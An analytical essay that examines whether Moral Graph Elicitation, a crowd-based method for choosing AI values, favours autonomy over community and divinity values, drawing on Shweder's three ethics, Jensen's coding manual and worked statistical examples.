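# Autonomy, community and divinity: testing which way crowd-endorsed value upgrades run

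## How crowds are asked which of two values is wiser

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a procedure for choosing the values that guide an AI system's answers. A chatbot interviews ordinary people about what matters in a hard case. The same people then read about someone who has exchanged one value for another, and judge whether that person became wiser. The result is a moral graph, a network of values connected by arrows, or edges. Each edge stands for a value upgrade, a change from one value to another that people judge to have made someone wiser in a given context. Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord of the Meaning Alignment Institute developed MGE with Ryan Lowe, then a researcher at OpenAI, which funded the work. In 2023, 500 Americans took part in a trial.

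If a crowd keeps judging that people grow wiser when they move from obedience or faith to personal choice, the result may reflect the voters' own values rather than wisdom. People who already prize personal choice would probably vote that way whether or not the change is a gain. An AI model that learns from the graph would apply the same preference to users who had no vote.

### From a contentious question to a values card

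Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the procedure in full in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* It starts with a contested question that a user might ask a chatbot. The trial used three of these scenarios. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent whose ten-year-old spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework asks how to make him behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 used. Each participant picks a scenario and tells an interviewing chatbot (GPT-4 with special instructions) what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

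People often answer with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks about a similar choice in the participant's own life, about someone the participant admires, or about the good thing the rule is meant to protect. It always returns to what the person paid attention to. Klingefjord and his co-authors call these criteria attentional policies, and they keep only those that matter to the person for their own sake. In their example, someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The person's value includes whether the place allows the intimacy the friendship needs, because that reflects what they cherish, but not whether it is open, which is a practical matter.

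The criteria that remain go onto a values card, under a title and a one-line description. The criteria are the part that counts. In a short talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) told his audience to ignore the title and description, which a language model writes. He used honesty as an example. One honest person notices how a statement feels in the body, another asks whether listeners might take the words to mean something stronger, and a third checks the methods behind the claim. These are three different values, so each gets its own card. Readers therefore can't tell from the titles alone which way an upgrade runs.

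A card can also differ considerably from the participant's opening remark. In the one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, a woman began by saying that life is sacred to God and that abortion would be murder. Under questioning, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant, said that her faith had matured since, and explained that she turns to the Bible when she does not know what to do. The chatbot drafted a card titled "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion. The chatbot replied that the process concerned her own values, and she accepted the card, but only for fellow Christians, a limit that does not appear on the card in the transcript. The interview thus began with a claim about what God forbids everyone and produced a card about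 believers observing their own religions.

Software then compares the new card with the existing ones and merges any two that would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things. When the researchers showed participants the merged cards, 95% felt the card represented them well.

### What "wiser" means

A simple vote on the cards would pick the most popular values. Klingefjord and his co-authors reject this because people's values improve with experience, and a popularity count would favour what they call "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They want to know how values relate to one another, so they need a definition of "wiser".

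Under their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, after learning to choose by A, the person no longer needs to choose by B in that context. B can become unnecessary either because A clarified what was really important about B or because A balanced B with other things that matter.

The idea of clarification comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that people use values as a language for evaluating their options, for example as noble or mundane. He calls it an "epistemic gain" when a new outlook corrects an error or omission in the old one. The idea of balance comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who writes of a "more comprehensive value" that determines when one concern should give way to another. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with honesty and tact, which can conflict. Respect for the person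 one is talking to may explain when each should come first.

An upgrade has to serve the same underlying good better than the old value did. A parent who stops caring about a child's curiosity and starts caring about a healthy family environment has moved on to a different good. Klingefjord and his co-authors call this a "shift in focus" rather than an upgrade.

The definition does not require a theory of what ultimately makes anything good. Its designers see this as a strength, because people can agree that a step was an improvement without agreeing on where all the steps should end. But the definition is based on what a person *considers* wiser, so an edge shows only that a change looked like a gain to the people who judged it. No number of votes of the same kind can establish whether it was a gain.

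### The story and the vote

Comparing two lists of criteria in the abstract is hard, so participants judge a story instead. GPT-4 groups cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For a given pair, it notes what both values were really about, what the change clarified about the old value, and how someone who holds the new value would see each criterion on the old card. It then uses these notes to write a short first-person story about making the change, told for example by someone who used to believe in discipline and came to trust curiosity.

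Participants see the story with both cards and say whether the person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. Each participant judges three stories, which the software selects for their closeness to the participant's own card. The people who vote on an edge therefore tend to have related concerns.

Only the story conveys the technical sense of "wiser" to voters. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee that voters understand the word as defined. The Meaning Alignment Institute's first account of the trial, *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), likewise describes the question as a proxy for agreement that the new value is more comprehensive.

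The two accounts differ somewhat on how votes become edges. In the 2024 paper, an edge requires a majority to agree. In the 2023 report, voters had four possible answers: the change was a gain in wisdom, a loss, a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or they were unsure. Its stricter rule removed an edge if a substantial minority thought it ran the other way, or if the answers scattered too widely over the four options. Under either rule, the graph records agreement, and a pair of values that divides people gets no edge. Each edge also carries a short description of the context in which it holds, such as advising someone in distress.

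### How PageRank passes votes along

The researchers find the winning values for a context using PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages by the links between them. A link from a highly ranked page counts for more than a link from an obscure one, and arrows in a moral graph work like links.

An invented case has three cards for telling a friend that a plan is bad: Reassurance, Candour and Tactful Candour. Some participants judge that a person who moves from Reassurance to Candour becomes wiser. Others judge the same of a move from Candour to Tactful Candour. Nobody compares Reassurance with Tactful Candour. On a simple count of incoming arrows, Candour and Tactful Candour tie at one each.

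PageRank breaks the tie. Every card receives the same base score, *b*, and passes on a fixed share of its total, customarily 85%, along its outgoing arrow:

- Reassurance has no incoming arrow and keeps *b*.
- Candour gets *b* + 0.85*b* = 1.85*b*.
- Tactful Candour gets *b* + 0.85 × 1.85*b*, or about 2.57*b*.

The scores, scaled to add up to one, are roughly 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47. (A card with no outgoing arrow shares its score evenly among all the cards, which raises *b* but does not change these proportions.) Tactful Candour scores highest because the votes for Candour over Reassurance also count towards its score, with less weight.

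Scores thus collect at the ends of chains. If most arrows in a graph point the same way, the top-ranked values can lie further in that direction than any single vote went. The choice of ranking rule affected the trial's results. In the abortion scenario, the card "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top under PageRank as votes came in, but slipped slightly under a direct count. It was the most common card among participants who said that they had had or considered an abortion, and Klingefjord and colleagues take its rise as a sign that the procedure identifies expertise. This evidence is thin, because the card came up in only about 13 of 60 such conversations (22%). The method also assumes that if people judge a second value wiser than a first, and a third wiser than the second, then the third is wiser than the first. The researchers think that this holds for at least one step and say that it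 needs more study.

### The 2023 trial

The researchers recruited 500 participants through Prolific, an online platform for finding research subjects, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes. Of all participants, 97% arrived at a values card, including people who had opened with a slogan. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 edges. It contained one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to their starting point, and the researchers left its edges out of the ranking.

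At three stories each, 500 people can give at most 1,500 judgements. Even if every judgement had gone to a pair that became one of the 100 edges in the 2024 paper, each edge would have only 15 on average, so a single edge may rest on a dozen people. The counts also differ between publications. The Meaning Alignment Institute reported 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider and dropped two because voters disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper reports 100 edges and says that unresolved conflicts led to an omission about 4% of the time. Anyone counting which way the edges point therefore has to say which version of the graph they used.

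In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed people their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. An appendix to the paper cites the 89% as the share of people with a less wise card who endorsed the winning card over their own. The survey question doesn't support that stronger claim, because people can think a result is fair without being persuaded by it.

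The institute stressed political agreement more than any other result. It found many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than either. This makes it less likely that one party's outlook shaped the graph, but it does little to rule out an outlook that both parties share. The researchers also did not match the sample on religion, which bears directly on any move away from faith.

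### What has become of the method

In its 2023 report, the institute planned a second graph with 100 cases instead of three and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting them and running the models would cost $50,000. The 2024 paper named Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as examples of countries where nobody yet knew how well the process would work. According to the paper, the team was already training a model on "a new, larger moral graph".

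The larger moral graph that the Meaning Alignment Institute went on to describe was synthetic, meaning that a language model generates the data. The institute's project list, *Research Applications*, lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress. A grant proposal by Klingefjord, in *Wise AI*, describes the same next step, which is to produce synthetic data according to the theories of moral learning behind MGE, train an open model on it, and have crowd workers evaluate the model. The resulting model came out in 2024. According to its documentation, *WiseLLama-8B*, a language model was given a chain of prompts to work out what was worth attending to in each user's situation, and the training data came from that reasoning. In the trial, people had voted on what a model wrote. For this training set a model did the moral reasoning as well, so the set adds no evidence about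 what crowds consider wiser.

Since then the Meaning Alignment Institute has turned to wider questions. Its listed posts up to February 2026 cover integrity in AI models, a new kind of market intermediary, and the joint alignment of AI and institutions, and none announces a second graph with human voters. In the most recent, *Model Integrity and Character*, Klingefjord defends the constitution, a long description of character, that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Edelman and colleagues still presented MGE in December 2025 as a leading example of their approach, but they cite results only from the American trial and list as an open question whether such methods can scale to larger and more diverse populations. The 2023 graph therefore remains the main published evidence on the direction of upgrades.

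### Three ethics, and three ways to explain a drift

Describing the direction of an upgrade requires a scheme that sorts values without ranking them. The cultural psychologist Richard Shweder offers one with three categories. The Ethic of Autonomy covers moral reasons about the interests, well-being, rights and choices of individuals, including oneself. The Ethic of Community covers reasons about duties, roles, loyalty and the welfare of groups. The Ethic of Divinity covers reasons about God's authority, sacred or natural law, and spiritual purity. The graph shows an autonomy drift if more of the endorsed upgrades move toward the Ethic of Autonomy than away from it.

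Such a drift could come from learning. People who have lived by duty or sacred law, and later by their own judgement, may have found that the later value kept what was good in the earlier one and corrected its faults. The arrows are supposed to represent this kind of improvement. If this explanation is right, people from other backgrounds who understand both values should tend to endorse the same upgrades.

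The direction of the arrows could also come from the sample's culture, meaning the moral outlook common among the people asked. A reader on the Second Renaissance forum, in the thread *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, worried that moral graphs simply elicit the values people already hold, and that people may hold wrong ones without being able to recognise it. If so, a graph from Lagos or Abu Dhabi might have many of its arrows reversed. The sample's age may matter as well as its nationality. The psychologist Lene Jensen has proposed a cultural-developmental template, a model in which people's use of each ethic changes over life in ways that depend on the ethics their culture favours.

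The third possibility is that the procedure produced the drift. GPT-4 chose which pairs of values to present and which value the narrator would leave behind, and it wrote the story of why the change was a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues list this model bias as a limitation and say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. If the story is the main reason voters endorse a change, the same voters should also endorse an equally well-written story in which someone gives up personal choice for duty or faith.

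## The three ethics and how moral reasons are sorted into them

The three ethics grew out of a dispute about which rules people regard as moral. In the 1970s the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began telling young children short stories about someone who breaks a rule. He asked whether the act would still be wrong at another school, or if the principal allowed it. By the age of four, most children thought hitting was wrong everywhere, whatever adults said, but that wearing pyjamas to school was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Turiel called the first kind of rule moral and the second conventional, and argued that moral rules concern harm, justice or rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* follows the long argument over whether he was right. Shweder, the first influential critic from outside Turiel's school of thought, drew his evidence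 from a Hindu temple town.

### The study in Bhubaneswar and Chicago

Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller published their study in 1987. An online edition of their report, Shweder's *Culture and moral development* (2012), describes the informants as children aged five to thirteen and adults of both sexes. The Indians came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families, the top and bottom of the caste order, in Bhubaneswar, Orissa. The Americans came from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, the secular neighbourhood around the University of Chicago.

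The researchers drew up their list of acts after preliminary fieldwork. It included acts that mattered mainly in India, such as eating beef, and acts that would be familiar in both places, such as ignoring the victim of an accident, breaking a promise to one's son or pushing into a cinema queue. It also covered forms of address, sleeping arrangements, wife beating and funeral rites. Informants said how serious each act was, whether people could change the rule against it, and whether the rule held elsewhere. These questions were close to Turiel's, so the answers could show which rules each group treated as moral.

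Both groups condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog and treated the rule against it as moral, as Turiel would have predicted. They disagreed about an eldest son who gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong in either case. The Indians considered both acts serious, and their judgments met Turiel's criteria for moral judgments. They judged many acts that he would have called conventional to be worse than acts of harm or unfairness, and they regarded very few rules as mere convention.

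The two neighbourhoods were an extreme contrast, orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple and families living around a modern university, so the results can't represent India and America as wholes. But Shweder needed only one community to make his case against Turiel. If people there treat diet and mourning as moral matters, and see no harm or injustice in breaking the rules, then morality covers more than Turiel's definition allows. The argument depends on their seeing no harm or injustice, and Turiel challenged that almost at once.

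### The person, the goal and the reasons

If morality includes more than harm, justice and rights, a theory of it needs categories for the rest. Shweder and Jensen were already using three ethics in the early 1990s. The name "big three" comes from a 1997 chapter by Shweder, Nancy Much, Mahapatra and Lawrence Park, which also sorted the ways people explain suffering.

Shweder explains the reasoning behind the scheme in his foreword to Jensen's *Moral Development in a Global World* (2015). People justify an act by linking it, through a chain of facts and consequences, to something that seems obviously good. He calls this end point a "terminal good" because the justification stops there. The many terminal goods found around the world include personal freedom, loyalty, piety, just deserts and modesty. The three ethics group them by the aspect of the self they appeal to.

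In the Ethic of Autonomy, a person is an individual with needs, desires and preferences. The moral goal is to recognise people's right to satisfy these and to make the means available. Typical reasons concern someone's interests, well-being or rights, or equality between individuals. Virtues include independence, self-expression and taking responsibility for oneself. People are free to act as long as they don't harm others or encroach on their rights. The ethic is much broader than its name suggests. A nurse who eases a stranger's pain because the stranger is suffering has an autonomy reason, even if nobody's freedom of choice is at issue.

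In the Ethic of Community, a person is a member of a family, school or nation, with a position in it. The goal is to carry out that position's duties and keep the group safe and working well. People who reason this way cite duty, custom, loyalty, self-restraint or the group's interests. Shweder also includes the mutual dependence of people of unequal rank. Helping a brother because he is a brother is a community reason, but helping him out of kindness because he is in pain is an autonomy reason.

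In the Ethic of Divinity, a person is a spiritual being whose goal is to come closer to what is pure or divine and to avoid degradation. The ethic's virtues include awe, faithfulness and humility, and its reasons appeal to divine or natural law, sacred texts or moral purity. Shweder argues that an atheist can still be moved by purity and sanctity, so a coder who looks only for religious words will miss some reasons of this type.

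Sorting a reason into an ethic does not show whether it is a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher William Frankena, distinguishes "moral" as the opposite of immoral from "moral" as the opposite of non-moral. Shweder and Turiel were arguing about the second meaning, but according to the encyclopedia, writers in this field sometimes slide from it to the first. Someone counting the edges that run toward Autonomy could easily make the same mistake.

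### Jensen's coding manual

Jensen turned the scheme into a manual for coding interviews, which she developed from 1991 onwards and printed as an appendix to her 2015 volume. Coders classify each reason a person gives, not the person or the verdict. They assign each reason to exactly one ethic, then to one of that ethic's 13 to 16 subcategories. Autonomy has subcategories such as "Rights" and "Self's Psychological Well-Being". Community has "Duty to Others" and "Social Order or Harmony Goals", and Divinity has "Scriptural Authority" and "God-Given Conscience". Because one person usually gives several reasons, the result is a profile. Someone who gives ten reasons might have five under Autonomy, three under Community and two under Divinity.

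Some invented remarks, on subjects like those in the 2023 trial, show how this works:

- "It's her body, and nobody else is entitled to decide." The speaker appeals to what an individual may claim against others. This is Autonomy, under "Rights".
- "He should do his homework. His parents work hard for him and he owes them that." The boy's own future does not come into it. This is Community, under "Duty to Others".
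- "I couldn't go against my conscience." This could go either way.

The last remark is ambiguous because people mean different things by conscience. If the speaker means that she would lie awake for months, the reason concerns her peace of mind and belongs to Autonomy, under "Self's Psychological Well-Being". If she means that God gave her a sense of right and wrong and she must not defy it, the reason belongs to Divinity, under "God-Given Conscience". An interviewer can find out which she means by asking what would be so bad about going against her conscience. A coder who has only the sentence has to guess, and a secular coder and a devout one may well guess differently.

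A sentence can also hold more than one reason. If someone says "Don't lie to your grandmother, because it would hurt her and the Bible forbids it," the coder splits the reason about an individual's feelings from the one about scripture and records both.

### How well the sorting holds up

A scheme like this is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. To check this, researchers usually have two coders classify the same material separately and compare the results. The percentage of matching answers can overstate the scheme's reliability when one category is very common, because the coders will often match by chance. Suppose each coder puts 70% of the values cards under Autonomy, 20% under Community and 10% under Divinity. If they had assigned the cards at random in those proportions, they would still be expected to agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, of them. Cohen's kappa,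 a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance. Coders who agree on 80% of the cards get a kappa of (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

High agreement between coders on interviews would not guarantee high agreement on values cards, because a card doesn't show what led up to a reason or how the speaker answered when pressed, as an interview can. Anyone who codes the moral graph therefore needs to measure agreement again on the cards, using coders who don't know which card in a pair the voters judged wiser.

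Another test is whether the coding separates groups that ought to differ. In a study published in 1998, Jensen interviewed 80 religiously liberal or conservative adults in India and the United States about moral issues in their own lives and about set topics such as divorce and suicide in terminal illness. In both countries, liberals gave more autonomy reasons and conservatives gave more divinity reasons. On terminal illness, for example, conservatives often said that only God, who gives life, may take it, while many liberals said that nobody should have to bear such pain. Both groups used community reasons about equally, and liberals in one country reasoned much like liberals in the other.

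Part of this was bound to happen, because giving religious reasons is close to what being a religious conservative means. The equal use of Community and the small gap between the countries are more informative, because the design did not guarantee them. They suggest that a sample's religious outlook may affect its mix of ethics more than its nationality does.

Shweder considers the framework robust because the researchers in Jensen's volume found all three ethics at every site. The volume covers groups as varied as Finnish adolescents, Hmong families, American evangelicals and children in India. The finding is still weaker than it sounds, because when coders must put every reason into one of three categories, they will probably find some for each category anywhere. It would be stronger if coders could also mark reasons as fitting none of the three, and rarely did. Shweder himself expects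 that critics will always find fault with the coding schemes.

Questionnaires don't need coders, because people respond to statements that the researchers have already assigned to an ethic. Valeschka Guerra and Roger Giner-Sorolla developed the Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale (CADS), which Guerra has used in six national cultures. Their chapter in the 2015 volume covers young adults in five countries. Jensen and Laura Padilla-Walker developed the Ethical Values Assessment (EVA). Researchers can analyze the responses with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers rise and fall together. If the three ethics are distinct, people who rate one divinity item highly should tend to rate the others highly too, and those ratings should predict their answers on duty less well.

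If answers to the Community and Divinity items were so closely correlated that they formed a single factor, they would show two outlooks rather than three, and a study of autonomy drift could hardly tell a move away from duty apart from a move away from sanctity. But even three clean factors would only describe how people differ from one another. They would not show that a coder can assign a given line on a card to one of the three ethics, which counting edges requires.

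The ethics can also support each other in a single act. Shweder gives the example of the Amish. Some Amish communities let young people spend time in the outside world before they decide whether to be baptised, and most return and accept the rules of the church. Their decision is a free choice, a commitment to a community and a religious act. A coder can record all three only if the young person states each reason separately.

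### Harm to the dead

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig answered the Bhubaneswar study the year it appeared, arguing that Shweder had mistaken a disagreement about facts for one about morality. Shweder himself had reported, in an earlier paper with Miller, that people in the town believed a father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken the day after the death. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that arouses sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it might have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering.

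On this account the informants were condemning harm, just as Americans do. Two parents can both think it wrong to poison a child and still disagree about a glass of water, if only one of them believes that the well is contaminated. They disagree about a fact, not about ethics. Turiel and his colleagues concluded that the Indians did not define morality more widely than Americans, but believed that many more acts were harmful.

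Americans disagree in the same way about abortion. In a 1991 study by Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb, many of the American school and college students who objected to abortion cited the harm to the unborn child. The woman in the MGE interview, who called life sacred and abortion murder, was appealing to both sanctity and harm.

Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, also argues that cultural psychologists such as Shweder treat a culture as if its members shared one view. Her evidence includes research among the Druze of Israel, a traditional community in which men have authority over their wives and daughters. Druze women and girls generally said that a wife or daughter should give way when the man objects to what she is doing. They explained that a man might otherwise divorce his wife, throw her out or hurt her. Most also said that such demands were unfair. An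 observer who saw only the obedience might attribute an Ethic of Community to these women, but fear for one's own safety is an autonomy reason. Jensen's manual can handle this because it codes reasons rather than conduct, but it still depends on people feeling free to state their reasons.

The objection about unseen harm also led to new experiments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, wrote stories about acts meant to be offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. They asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone was hurt. They reported in 1993 that people in Recife, the poorer and less westernised of the Brazilian cities, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs. Social class made a larger difference than location, and poorer groups moralised more in all three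 cities.

Haidt's team, like Shweder's, had asked whether someone should stop or punish the offender. Turiel's school rejects this question as a test of morality because people also punish breaches of convention. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues avoided this problem in studies from 2016 and 2020 by using questions much closer to Turiel's. Their participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless. Turiel's own 1991 study had found something similar with incest, which many students judged wrong everywhere and regardless of the law, usually without mentioning harm. Turiel and his co-authors reserved the word "moral" for other cases, which looks more like a decision about terminology than a finding.

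The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the cross-cultural question is still open. The experiments make it unlikely that every moral judgement is based on harm. We learn less from them about the widow and the son, because people in Bhubaneswar saw harm in those cases.

### Shweder's answer

Shweder's 2015 foreword does not mention the objection, but his account of terminal goods supplies an answer. Every moral argument relies on beliefs about facts, so finding such beliefs in Bhubaneswar does not show which ethic people are using. The coder has to find where the chain of reasons ends. In the son's case, it leads from the haircut and the chicken to the father's soul and then to salvation, after which a believer has no further reason to give. Salvation makes sense as a good only if people have souls and a place in a sacred order, and this idea of the person defines the Ethic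 of Divinity. Shweder can therefore be right that the townspeople had a separate ethic even if Turiel is right that they feared for the father.

Shweder also describes beliefs in the town that don't divide cleanly into facts and values, because they treat justice as part of nature. Residents hold that a moral career extends over many lives, that people are born with spiritual debts, and that nature is just, so everyone gets what their actions deserve. On this view, a person's place in society is a matter of personal responsibility, not luck.

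The reply works better for the son than for the widow. The reasoning in her case goes from appetite to her husband's spirit to great suffering, and an informant's objection could rest on any of these steps. Someone who mainly dreads the suffering has a reason much like the one for not kicking a dog. In both cases, it would help to ask informants whether eating the food would still be wrong if it made no difference to the dead. Those who say no were worried about harm, while those who say yes have a reason that Turiel's account does not cover.

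### What the dispute means for a values card

MGE has an advantage here because its values cards record criteria that matter to a person for their own sake, which are close to what Shweder means by terminal goods. A card should therefore capture roughly the last step in a chain of justification, and should be easier to code than a stray remark. The drawback is that it leaves out the steps that led there.

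Suppose an invented card for mourners has the criterion "conduct that brings peace to the dead". A coder who follows Turiel could treat the dead as individuals whose welfare is at stake and choose Autonomy, while a coder who follows Shweder would choose Divinity. Suppose voters then judge it wiser to attend to "ways of grieving that feel true to the mourner", which is plainly an autonomy criterion. The coder who follows Shweder would record a move toward Autonomy, but the coder who chose Autonomy for the first card would record no move. The sensible course is to count the edges under both rules and see whether the overall direction changes.

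The story that links two cards can also hide a change of belief. A narrator who stops worrying about his father's soul may have learned something about what matters in mourning, or he may have stopped believing in souls. An upgrade should serve the same underlying good better, and losing a belief about the afterlife does not obviously do that. The edge between the two cards would look the same in either case.

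Religious vocabulary can make a card look like Divinity when it belongs to another ethic. The card "Religious Adherence", from the abortion interview, belongs to Divinity if its point is that people should obey God, but to Autonomy if its point is that each user is entitled to live by his or her own faith. Most cards have several criteria, so a card, like a person, will often have a profile across the three ethics. A card with four criteria might be half Community, a quarter Autonomy and a quarter Divinity, and forcing it into one ethic would exaggerate some upgrades and conceal others.

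Jensen's subcategories are worth keeping in any such count. Autonomy includes every reason about an individual's welfare, so an upgrade from enforcing a rule to noticing that a child is unhappy counts as a move toward it, as does an upgrade from obedience to free choice. A tally of the three ethics alone would add these together, and only the subcategories can show whether voters were favouring personal choice or asking the adviser to pay attention to someone in distress.

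## Which way the published upgrades run

Once coders can assign values cards to the three ethics, they can count which way a moral graph runs. Two coders who can't see the votes label both cards on every edge. Each edge then falls into one of nine cells, according to the ethic of the old value and the ethic of the new one. This invented graph has 100 edges, as many as the real one:

| Old value | New value: Autonomy | New value: Community | New value: Divinity |
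|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 34 | 7 | 3 |
| Community | 21 | 14 | 2 |
| Divinity | 9 | 4 | 6 |

Thirty edges move toward Autonomy, 21 from Community and 9 from Divinity. Ten move away from it, 7 to Community and 3 to Divinity. The other 60 neither enter nor leave Autonomy, so they count for neither side. Net drift is the number of moves toward Autonomy minus the number away from it, divided by all moves into or out of it:

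(30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5

The measure ranges from −1, where every such move leads away from Autonomy, to +1, where every one leads toward it, and is 0 when the two directions balance.

A sign test measures how likely luck alone is to produce a count at least this lopsided, treating each of the 40 moves as the toss of a fair coin. Forty tosses give 30 or more heads about once in 900 tries, and a split at least that uneven in either direction about once in 450, so luck would be a poor explanation for the invented result.

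In the same table, Community gains 11 edges and loses 23, for a net drift of −0.35, while Divinity gains 5 and loses 13, for −0.44. These separate figures help because the total for Autonomy could be the same whether a crowd had given up on sacred law alone or on duty as well. The number of moves matters too, since a graph with three moves toward Autonomy, one away from it and 96 edges that don't move would also score 0.5, despite hardly drifting.

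Some cards mix criteria from different ethics, so a second version of the count is needed that doesn't assign each card to a single ethic. It measures drift as the average change in the autonomy share across all edges. For example, if a quarter of the criteria on the old card are autonomy reasons and three quarters on the new card are, that edge raises the share by 0.5. If the two versions point in opposite directions, the result depends on the coding and deserves little weight.

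### Shared cards and lopsided pools

The sign test assumes that the moves are independent, but they can't be in a moral graph because they share cards. Each edge joins two cards, and the 2023 graph had a hundred edges but only 85 cards, so the average card belonged to more than two edges. Suppose that 15 of the 30 moves toward Autonomy in the invented graph lead to a single card about making an informed choice. Voters may have liked that card for a reason unrelated to autonomy, such as clear wording. Without it, the count is 15 to 10 and net drift falls to 0.2. A fair coin tossed 25 times would land heads at least 15 times in about one trial out of five. A mistake in coding that card would also affect all 15 moves.

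A better test keeps the arrows fixed, randomly reassigns the existing Autonomy, Community and Divinity labels among the cards, and recalculates the drift, repeating this thousands of times. If very few of the shuffled graphs drift as far as the real one, the result is unlikely to be an accident of which cards have the most arrows. Removing each card in turn would show whether the result depends on any one of them. Some people also voted on more than one arrow, so the same few may have decided several neighbouring ones. Repeating the calculation with random subsets of voters would show how much that matters.

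The number of winning cards from each ethic depends partly on how many such cards people bring to the process. If 70% of the cards they bring are Autonomy cards, about 70% of the top-ranked cards will be too, even if voters have no preference among the ethics. Seven Autonomy cards among ten winners would therefore not be evidence of a preference. Net drift avoids this problem. If arrows join cards from that pool at random, 21% (0.7 × 0.3) run from Autonomy to another ethic and 21% (0.3 × 0.7) run the other way, so they cancel out, as they would for any other starting mix.

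The definition of an upgrade gives some reason to expect few moves in either direction. The new value is supposed to serve the same underlying good as the old one, and the three ethics classify reasons by the kind of good they ultimately appeal to. Someone who gives up duty for personal choice has usually replaced one good with another, which Klingefjord and colleagues would call a shift in focus. If MGE works as they intend, most edges should join two cards from the same ethic. An edge between ethics deserves a closer look because the old card may have been about an individual's good all along, the new card may combine both goods, or the voters may have accepted a shift in focus as a gain in wisdom.

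If few upgrades cross into or out of Autonomy, the 2023 graph may be too small to show which way they run. Researchers conventionally disregard a result that chance would produce more than 5% of the time. With 40 crossings, a split of 27 to 13 passes that test, which is a net drift of 0.35. With ten crossings, the split must be at least 9 to 1, a net drift of 0.8.

### Discipline and curiosity

The best-documented upgrade in the graph leads from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", in the context of problems with motivation. Klingefjord and colleagues print both cards, the story voters read, and the notes GPT-4 made while writing it.

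At first, this looks like a move from Community to Autonomy. The scenario is about a parent who wants a ten-year-old to behave, and Shweder lists self-restraint among the concerns of the Ethic of Community. The curiosity card is easy to code as Autonomy. An adviser following it looks for moments when "the user's eyes light up with interest", for signs of genuine curiosity, and for chances to guide people toward their passions, all of which concern an individual's own interests.

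The discipline card is harder to code. Its criteria are examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement from disciplined actions. None of them is about a duty to one's parents, the needs of the family or respect for authority. Only the last gives a reason for wanting discipline, and a sense of achievement belongs to the individual. GPT-4's notes likewise describe a narrator who wanted discipline for achievement and personal growth. A coder who follows the stated reasons would put both cards under Autonomy and record no move. The coding could reasonably go either way.

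The story has even less to do with obedience. The narrator keeps to strict routines and ends up exhausted, then talks to a friend about astronomy and spends happy hours reading about it, with no need for force. No parent or child appears. The Meaning Alignment Institute summed up the result as broad agreement that it is wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than just to discipline the child. A voter who read this story could easily agree that the narrator had learned something and still think that a ten-year-old should do his homework because his parents have told him to.

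### Two directions in matters of faith

"Religious Adherence", the card from the abortion interview, has four criteria:

- situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing that come from keeping to religious principles
- actions in line with the user's beliefs
- the consequences of not keeping to them

On these criteria the natural coding is Divinity, though Autonomy remains possible.

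The card belongs to a branch of the graph on religion, where the winning card is "Faith-anchored personal growth". According to Klingefjord and colleagues, ChatGPT should, under the winning card, consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. An appeal to conscience can belong to either Divinity or Autonomy, depending on what the person means by it. The words "faith-anchored" favour Divinity, but this coding is also doubtful.

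If both cards are under Divinity, the three-by-three table records no move. Yet going from keeping a religion's principles to working out one's own relationship with it is a substantial change, and many devout people would see it as a large concession to the individual. Jensen's subcategories would record this change, since they list "Scriptural Authority" and "God-Given Conscience" separately.

The researchers present the same change as a reduction in ideology. They had a language model score each participant's opening message from 1 to 5, and it rated the woman's message the most ideological answer to the abortion question. They told the model to look for political slogans, attempts to persuade, and strong judgements about how other people live. A claim that God's law binds everyone is always a strong judgement of this kind. Moving from what God forbids to what a person's own conscience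 advises is therefore very likely to lower the score, and a coder might well record the same move as a step toward Autonomy, so the fall in ideology is not separate evidence that the new value is wiser.

The woman's own account of how her faith matured ran in the opposite direction. She was already a Christian at the time of her pregnancy scare, but said she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself". She remembered being scared and worried, and felt she had not thought through the full outcome of her actions. She had since stopped being pro-choice, and now thought about how others would feel as well as looking to the Bible.

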